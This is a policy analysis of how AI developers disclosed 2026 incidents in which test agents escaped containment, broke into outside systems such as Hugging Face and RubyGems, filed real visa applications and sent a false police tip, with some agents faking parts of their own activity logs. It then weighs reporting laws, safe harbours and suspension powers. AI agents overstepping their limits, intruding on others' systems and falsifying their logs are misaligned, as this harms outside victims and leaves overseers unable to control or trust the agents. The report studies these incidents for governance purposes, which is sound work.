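The RubyGems incident took longer to become public. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages, partly by trying to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

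The same article says that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident either. However, other outlets quote a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirming on 7 September that the Commission had received a report. His account is more likely to be right because it comes from a named source. He would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so it may have arrived only after the story broke.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more delayed disclosures. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

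### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. It published within nine days of starting the search. This is the best example of one company's openness prompting another's, although Anthropic may also have expected the three organisations to check their own records after the news about Hugging Face.

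In October, Anthropic disclosed several more incidents. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic had itself reported the matter to the government.

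Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew. Better monitoring would have shortened that part of the delay, but a penalty for concealment would not have.

The table sets out who revealed each incident first and whether the law required a report.

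| Incident | Who revealed it first | Delay | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | The victim, 16 July | OpenAI admitted it 2 days after its alert, about 8 weeks after the first signs | EU: disputed, but OpenAI reported it; California: none, according to officials |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic, 30 July | At most 9 days after it began searching | EU: disputed; California: none |
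| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it weeks after its leaders knew | EU: unclear, but OpenAI reported it; California: none |
| RubyGems, May (OpenAI) | Outside researchers, 11 September | About 4 months after the event | EU: unclear; no formal report |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI, to the Australian government | A month after discovery | US: none clear |
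| Three companies (Google) | Google, after a newspaper's enquiry | Nearly 2 months | US: none clear |
| Visa applications, May and August (Anthropic) | Anthropic, October | About 2 to 5 months after the applications | US: none clear |
| False police tip, July (Anthropic) | Anthropic, October | A week or two after discovery | US: none clear |

### Does EU law cover a failed test?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act sets no specific number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Fortune (2026) mentions a two-day limit for the most severe incidents.

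Lawyers disagree on whether the breach of Hugging Face was a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing the answers to a test does not clearly fit any of these categories. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding. The wiki incident is even harder to fit into the definition, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

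Two papers also disagree on whether the EU AI Act applies to such tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype it never meant to release. On that basis, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the breach probably falls outside the duty to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) disagrees, but warns that future breaches may escape the duty.

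The case for a duty to report is fairly strong here because a second model took part. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset, and DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology firms, points out that this model was on sale in Europe. OpenAI had also signed the code of practice, whose reporting commitments cover a model's whole life and not just its time on the market, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape does not count as such testing because the Act defines the phrase as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory.

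The argument for a duty to report would be much weaker if the breach had involved only the prototype and its developer had not signed the code. A developer in that position could stay silent about a breach involving its most capable model at the stage when outsiders know least about the model. It would face no penalty for concealment, because the law would not have required a report.

### Why California did not require a report

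Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The breach caused no such harm to Hugging Face.

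The fourth kind does not require anyone to have been harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That conclusion seems hasty, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that the test was not designed to elicit this deception, though it would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

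Even a reportable incident would not have become public through SB 53, because developers file these reports confidentially. In 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days, but they define a reportable incident in essentially the same way, so the shorter deadline won't affect incidents that the definition excludes.

### How Brussels responded

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, most of which it was not already talking to.

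On 11 September, the day the RubyGems research appeared, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. But Regnier was answering a question, and he named no model that the Commission meant to recall.

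By mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests too. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Two days later the Commission was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

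A recall would be ill-suited to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had never put the main model on sale, so the Commission could not take it off the market, and OpenAI had already deactivated the model and restricted access to it. The Commission could recall GPT-5.6 Sol, but customers use a version with the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. The fault lay in how OpenAI contained its experiments, so taking a product away from European users would mostly be a punishment, and the company could keep running the same experiments.

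### Florida's request and the White House's demand

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop the company from building new models without independent safeguards and keep minors off ChatGPT. The court seems not to have ruled by early December. It may hesitate to halt one of the world's largest AI research programmes. If it did halt the programme, it would have to decide what counts as a new model.

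After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced days earlier, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. No federal law clearly requires this. But the administration had taken Fable offline in June with a single letter, so developers have reason to treat its demands as more than advice.

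The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reports. This is awkward for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted. Pilots in 1975 would not admit mistakes to an agency they distrusted, and a promise of leniency might mean as little to a company in conflict with the department that receives its reports.

Voluntary federal guidance followed the next day. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is harmed. It also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing both with three federal agencies. The message board that OpenAI's team saw in May would probably have qualified as a control incident, although it didn't meet California's definition or, arguably, the EU's.

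### Did authorities use the disclosures against the companies?

Florida has used OpenAI's disclosures to seek restrictions on ChatGPT. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state's request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke free of their constraints, hacked other companies' servers and got into government websites. Attorney General Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026). Florida was already suing OpenAI, but the disclosures gave it a reason to ask for much more.

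In Europe, the planned investigations concern the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office, and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. OpenAI's case is weak evidence on whether honesty leaves a company worse off, because Hugging Face had already published the attack and called in law enforcement. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence, because the company went looking for incidents, found three, published them within days and handed over documents, and it now faces a formal investigation. OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems and has so far faced no known investigation specifically about it.

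The comparison is not entirely fair to the Commission. The RubyGems researchers alleged an attempt to exploit a flaw, while Anthropic's models gained access, and a regulator should look into the more serious case whoever reported it. An investigation is also not a penalty, and the Commission may treat Anthropic's openness as a reason for leniency. But the Act does not guarantee this, and a developer deciding what to publish next will notice which incidents the Commission chose to investigate.

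California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. But in the visa case, the known response was a general demand for faster disclosure, and Anthropic faced no reported penalty.

Legal risk may affect how much a company discloses in a report as well as whether it files one. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to prove. Regnier said that incident reports must be "precise and accurate" about the planned remedies. A company whose admissions Florida has used to build a case has a reason to write vaguer reports.

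### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events and promised a framework within weeks. It published one on 16 September, together with further cases of misalignment. The framework is meant to speed up incident reporting. It applies to misbehaviour that would not count as a security breach, and so addresses the gap that had kept the wiki incident undisclosed.

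The promise came before the Commission's recall warning, so the warning cannot have prompted it, although it may have made the company act faster. Press coverage is a more likely cause, because the wiki story had just exposed OpenAI as slow and its leaders were facing questions about what else they knew.

A company's own framework is also easier to change than a law, and the company decides whether an event qualifies. The Australian case shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Most of that delay predates the framework, but any deadline that runs from when a company confirms an incident allows a long investigation first, as the five-day rule for American car recalls does.

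### What staff can say

Employees can also bring an incident to light, but a dispute at OpenAI has made doing so look riskier. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

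Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control who receives details of unpatched flaws, and an employee can break such a rule while raising a genuine concern. The effect on colleagues may be the same either way. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, an engineer who knows of an unreported incident is now less likely to mention it outside the company, and the company is less likely to be found out, though nobody has measured whether this has happened.

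### Would the incidents have come out anyway?

Every incident in the table reached somebody else's computers. Hugging Face had logs, the State Department had 20 odd applications and the Philadelphia police had a tip that led nowhere. Even where the victims had noticed nothing, the companies could not be sure they never would. On the earlier figures, Wren's maker would report an incident even without a discount once it put the chance of detection at about 23 percent. If its model had broken into three organisations, each with an independent 10 percent chance of tracing the intrusion, the chance that at least one would succeed is 27 percent, which is above that threshold. Anthropic's disclosure in July is therefore consistent with self-interest as well as with a sense of duty.

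The message board in May came closest to being an incident that only insiders could see. OpenAI described it fully in August, after the attack on Hugging Face had forced an investigation. Without that attack, the public might never have heard of it.

The companies also had reasons to disclose that were unrelated to regulation. In October Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that hides serious problems before such a sale. News that a model can hack other companies also partly advertises the model. And the threat of suspension was still fairly remote. The Commission had never recalled a model, and Washington's one shutdown had followed a report by Amazon, not by the model's developer. Developers might behave differently if an authority suspended a model because its developer had reported a fault.

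GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers, the breached companies and government evaluators. It does not list mandatory reporting systems among these sources. For example, in October the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, published an account of a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

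In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that the others' silence did not prove they had nothing to disclose. Incidents at Google and Meta have since become public, which suggests that some incidents had been kept secret, though no one knows how many. Some of these incidents may have happened after July, so they do not prove that either company was hiding anything at the time. The developers that have still disclosed nothing may contain their models better, monitor them less closely, or have decided not to tell anyone.

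## How could a suspension power be designed so that companies still report?

Companies are more likely to report an incident if a prompt report usually leads to a short, narrow restriction, while hiding it leads to a longer suspension and a separate penalty. The authority also needs its own ways of finding incidents, because a lighter sanction won't persuade a company that is sure it will never be caught. No law in force combines these features. The most detailed American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has good rules on time limits and returning models to service but gives companies little in exchange for a report. No design fully solves the hardest case, in which a company honestly reports a model that is too dangerous to leave running.

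Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

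Anthropic has circulated a competing draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft sets the same harm threshold but would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Both texts are only proposals.

### Lighter treatment for a prompt report

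A safe harbour could protect companies that report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, keep the evidence and help with the repair. They would face no punitive suspension and only a small part of the usual fine. The authority could still restrict the model for as long as it is dangerous.

GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements. A pilot makes sense because nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a safe harbour. An authority could offer one for two years and have auditors check how many incidents companies still failed to report.

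*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the scheme were voluntary, companies could pay a kind of bond before joining and get the money back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. A company that stayed silent about an incident could lose an instalment, but only if the authority learned that it had held something back, so the bond would work no better than a fine against incidents that nobody discovers.

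The FRONTIER Act contains no safe harbour for developers. It would keep incident reports confidential, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and Florida's attorney general has already used OpenAI's public disclosures in court. The bill gives far more protection to the licensed auditors who would check the largest developers. Nobody could sue an auditor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

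### Does a safe harbour excuse recklessness?

Suppose the company that makes Wren, an AI model, knows that its picture feature can make people appear naked, releases the feature anyway, and reports the first complaint within a day. If reporting gave full protection from suspension, the company would avoid that sanction for a risk it took deliberately.

A safe harbour can exclude companies whose responsible managers knew of the specific fault before release and did nothing about it, or that failed to repair the same fault after an earlier incident. Victims would also keep their right to compensation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, treats liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as the framework's backstop. That position is compatible with a safe harbour that covers only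 fines and punitive suspensions. A legislature could also stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other documents.

The exclusion creates a problem because developers often have some warning before a failure. OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving notes for one another weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and a prosecutor might argue that this counted as knowledge. If companies lost their protection over every missed warning, few would rely on the safe harbour. The authority should therefore have to prove that managers knew. Even a reckless company should keep a small part of the discount, so that the penalty for hiding an incident is always heavier than the penalty for reporting it.

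### A separate penalty for hiding

A penalty for concealing an incident should apply even if the incident turned out to be harmless. Otherwise a company could hide a near miss without risking a penalty, even though the same fault might hurt someone next time.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the $1 million maximum penalty of California's SB 53, which is already law, but counts each day as a new violation, so a company that failed to report for a year could be fined $365 million. That might be enough to make companies report if reporting cost them little. On the earlier figures, with a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would need to reach $240 million if a report cost Wren's maker $60 million, which would take 240 days. If a report still led to the full 18-day suspension, the penalty would need to reach $3.24 billion, which would take almost nine years.

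The total owed under a daily penalty is also smallest in the first weeks, when a report would be most useful. Adding a large fixed sum would correct this.

Such a penalty could catch companies that had honestly misjudged an unclear event. The bill's penalty for failing to report does not depend on intent, so a company could be penalized for an engineer's wrong guess. It would be fairer to reserve the heavy penalty for companies that knew about an incident or deliberately avoided finding out. Regulators could also accept a short first report that the company could correct later, and the bill lets companies amend their reports. Accepting short first reports would also address a concern in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that deadlines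 produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that the company has already found the cause.

The FRONTIER Act sensibly counts its 72-hour reporting deadline from the moment the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer could not delay the deadline by investigating slowly, as American car makers can.

### Who should receive the reports?

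Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, railways and pesticides. They found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible for harm, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Companies will not volunteer information to a regulator if they expect it to fine them. An authority that pursues both goals may therefore need two systems.

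An investigation body separate from the enforcement agency could receive reports, obtain the logs and tell other developers what to check. It would have no power to fine or suspend, and it could pass a report to the agency only if it found a crime or a continuing danger. The agency could still punish anything it proved from other evidence. NASA's reporting system for pilots uses a similar separation.

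Neither current law nor the main American bill separates the roles in this way. In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports about models and enforces the rules. GovAI adds that the EU does not require outside investigations of incidents or make developers routinely share the lessons. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports and advise the Secretary on suspensions, so developers would be reporting to the department that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June.

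An industry group that includes the Linux Foundation has proposed a voluntary alternative, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report an incident to the exchange within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". This would limit the enforcer's role, but TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, a software vendor's newsletter, points out that the reports would go to the alliance itself and that members would get no formal protection for disclosing. A company might be as reluctant to report an incident to its competitors as to a regulator.

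Separating the investigator from the enforcer could delay the response to an emergency. If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, the investigator can't spend a week deciding whether to tell the enforcer. The law would need a written test for which cases the investigator must pass on within hours, and companies would have to know that test in advance. There are so few developers that anonymity would protect them very little, so the law would also have to ban using a report against the company that filed it.

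GovAI wants companies to have a legal duty to report near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels, partly because too many trivial reports could bury the important ones. The forum's members also stand to benefit from having fewer duties. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May shows the weakness of a voluntary channel, because the company's leaders did not recognise what it meant and so would have had no reason to report it. A duty to report near misses to a body that cannot punish companies would largely address both concerns if the definition excluded trivial events.

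### Severity thresholds

With a published severity scale, companies could know what to expect before they report. If a model tried and failed to escape from a test, the developer might only have to include a line in a quarterly summary. If a model entered another company's systems, the developer would have 72 hours to report it, and the authority would normally leave the product on sale. If a model gave workable help with a biological weapon, the authority would restrict it immediately. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks could supply some of the levels, but it does not attach legal consequences to them.

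The FRONTIER Act sets a much lower threshold for reporting than for suspension. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, while an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Most reports would describe incidents far too small to justify a suspension, which should reassure companies. But the bill does not define "loss of control". Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill.

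Companies have an incentive to classify incidents just below any threshold. Factual tests make this harder. Under the SAFE proposal, a member would have to report if its AI accessed somebody else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised. An engineer can usually check these facts in the logs. One of the tests in the FRONTIER Act, whether an event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", depends more on judgement, and a company could readily get legal advice that an event did not meet it.

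A scale will also miss some dangers nobody has foreseen. The authority should be able to go beyond the scale in such cases, but only if it gives its reasons in writing. Otherwise companies will stop trusting the scale.

### Restricting a model before suspending it

If Wren's only fault is in its picture feature, switching off that feature protects the public just as well as taking the whole chatbot offline would, and it costs the company much less. The authority should have to choose the narrowest order that removes the danger and explain why anything milder would fail.

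The FRONTIER Act allows partial orders, which could apply only to particular users, uses or ways of reaching the model, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. The bill does not require the Secretary to start with the narrowest option, but the Secretary must lift an order to the extent that the suspended use would no longer be dangerous, which has nearly the same effect.

Orders could also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's recall power seems not to reach. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one such model. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million a day. Wren's maker takes in $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it, but a person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

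A second House bill would require developers to build the controls that partial orders depend on. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require leading companies to be able to slow or suspend their models as well as shut them down. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order these measures.

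A narrow restriction can fail if the same ability is available by another route. Grok stopped generating images that undressed people in its own app, but another app built on the same model still generated them. An order should therefore name the dangerous ability and cover every product that offers it. Outside testers could try to get around the restriction in the first two days, and the authority could widen the order if they succeeded.

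### Conditions for return, and a quick appeal

The Commerce Department gave no reasons in its June letter to Anthropic, and members of Congress later had to ask what would end the controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met the criteria, and respond within 14 days to a company's request to lift it.

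The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before it was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. These limits are still long for a company with one main product. Wren's maker would lose $900 million in the first 45 days and $2.7 billion over the 135 days of both orders.

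Published criteria could encourage narrow repairs, such as Anthropic's filter against Amazon's technique, so the authority could keep some test prompts secret and also test for related faults. The authority should also be able to renew a suspension, so that a dangerous model does not automatically return to the market when the deadline passes.

The FRONTIER Act's appeal process is less reassuring. A company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days. The Secretary would also have to justify the order and show the company the information behind it. But the department that issued the order would also hear the appeal, and courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore be offline for 45 days without a court reviewing the order. This makes reporting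 riskier, because an official's mistake would take so long to correct.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not send another letter like June's on that ground, but they might still be able to send one that gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

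Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court before a model could be blocked, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also bar state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

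Anthropic had lost two models to an unexplained order four months earlier, so it had good reason to want a judge involved, and it also had an obvious interest in making orders hard to issue. In June it had called for governments to be able to block dangerous models, with fines that rise for repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A spokesperson defended the October draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

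Requiring a court order before any suspension would make honest reporting safer for companies, because no official could suspend a product alone. But it could also leave a dangerous model running while lawyers argued. A better compromise would let the authority suspend a model at once but require a judge to review the order within seven days. A mistaken suspension would then cost Wren's maker about $140 million instead of $900 million.

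| | Status | Who can stop a model | When a court is involved | Who checks developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | European Commission | Afterwards, if the company sues | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Nobody | When the state seeks a penalty | No mandatory outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Secretary of Commerce | After a final order | Auditors; licensed ones for the largest developers |
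| Anthropic's draft | Proposed | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Before any order | Evaluators who certify themselves |

### Finding incidents that nobody reports

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on audits to raise the chance of detection. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor could see internal records and interview staff, would write a report at least every six months, and would tell the Secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

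An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has an incentive to find few problems. The FRONTIER Act's licences and rules on conflicts of interest are meant to prevent this. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer would still choose its auditor, so the concern applies there too, though less strongly. The authority could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry.

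Auditors also need records to examine. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. The SAFE proposal lists useful records to keep for incidents, including prompts, logs of what an agent did and the credentials it used. An authority could require companies to keep these records for a year and treat deleting them after an incident as concealment. The duty should apply to all companies, because the records can be used as evidence against a company, and a careful company should not expose itself to more liability than a careless one by keeping them. To protect privacy, the duty could cover tests and autonomous agents but not ordinary conversations. The records would also have to be stored where the model cannot change them, since OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs.

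GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help victims such as Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agent had attacked it. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone send the government a confidential report. Experience in aviation suggests that this is worth doing. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent filed by others. Cloud companies and the victims of AI agents could similarly report incidents or add details that developers leave out.

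Employees know about incidents that leave no trace outside the company. California and the EU already protect some employees who report them. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it noted that the law protects employees who report violations of its rules or specific, substantial dangers to the public. The EU applies its general whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, so an employee could be fired for using its confidential channel. The bill would also override SB 53's reporting rules. SB 53's protection for employees might survive, but it would cover fewer kinds of violation.

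Companies worry, with some justification, that staff will reveal trade secrets or explain how to exploit an unfixed fault. A law could protect staff who report to the authority or to an approved outside evaluator without protecting every disclosure to the press. SB 53 protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it would probably not protect an employee who went to an evaluator such as METR. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were in a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator.

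All of this requires staff and money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office. The bill says only that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint the Under Secretary, and it provides no budget beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. An office that cannot read the reports it receives or check its auditors would do little to raise the chance of detection.

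### When an honest report still has to stop the model

A safe harbour can protect a company from punishment, but it shouldn't prevent the authority from suspending a dangerous model. If Wren's maker finds that Wren will help a beginner make a biological weapon, the authority must suspend Wren until the company has fixed it, however promptly the company reported the problem. The law should make this explicit. If companies believed that reporting guaranteed their model would stay available, the first suspension after an honest report would discourage other companies from reporting.

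The authority could lower the cost of such a suspension without leaving the danger in place by requiring developers to keep a tested older version ready, as OpenAI had when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. This helps only if the older version lacks the same fault. If it preserved half of Wren's revenue, 18 days without the new version would cost $180 million instead of $360 million. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the concealment penalty needed to make the company report would fall from $3.24 billion to $1.44 billion, which is still above the EU's ceiling of $1.2 billion for this company.

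For the most dangerous faults, the authority cannot rely on self-interest to make a company report. It needs outside testing before release, protection for staff who speak up, and criminal penalties for managers who knowingly hide a threat to people's lives, with an exemption for anyone who reports in time.

### One incident under two regimes

One night, a version of Wren's model that can carry out tasks by itself escapes from a test. It finds a password and enters a small software supplier's server, where it does no lasting damage. An engineer at Wren's maker notices two days later. The company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone outside it will find out.

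Under the first regime, the authority automatically suspends Wren for 18 days after any incident, whether the company reports it or not. Reporting would cost the company $360 million, while hiding the incident would cost an average of $36 million, so the managers close the gap in the test environment and tell nobody. The supplier doesn't change its password, and other developers with the same gap get no warning. A concealment penalty of $1.2 billion would not change the decision, because hiding the incident would still cost only $156 million on average.

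Under the second regime, the company must report within 72 hours, and it does. The authority orders it to switch off Wren's ability to act on other computers but lets the chatbot and the picture feature keep running. The supplier changes its password the same day. The investigation body sends other developers a description of the gap. Outside testers find that the company's first repair blocks the original escape but not a similar one, and the company fixes that too. The restriction ends after ten days, by which time the company has lost $30 million in revenue and spent $20 million on repairs and tests.

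If the company had hidden the incident and been caught, it would have faced an 18-day suspension and a separate $600 million penalty.

| | Automatic suspension | Temporary restriction and discount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $360 million | $50 million |
| Cost if the authority finds a hidden incident | $360 million | $960 million |
| Average cost of hiding, at 10 percent | $36 million | $96 million |
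| Cheaper choice for the company | Hide | Report |

The second regime also gives the company more reason to prevent the escape, even though the first looks much stricter. If the company makes the cheaper choice under each regime, the incident costs it $50 million under the second and an average of $36 million under the first.

The second regime still fails if the chance of detection is very low. At 2 percent, hiding the escape would cost the company $19 million on average, and it would keep quiet. It would report if it thought the chance was above about 5 percent. Preserved logs, an auditor with access to them and a few engineers who could safely speak to the authority might well raise the chance to that level.
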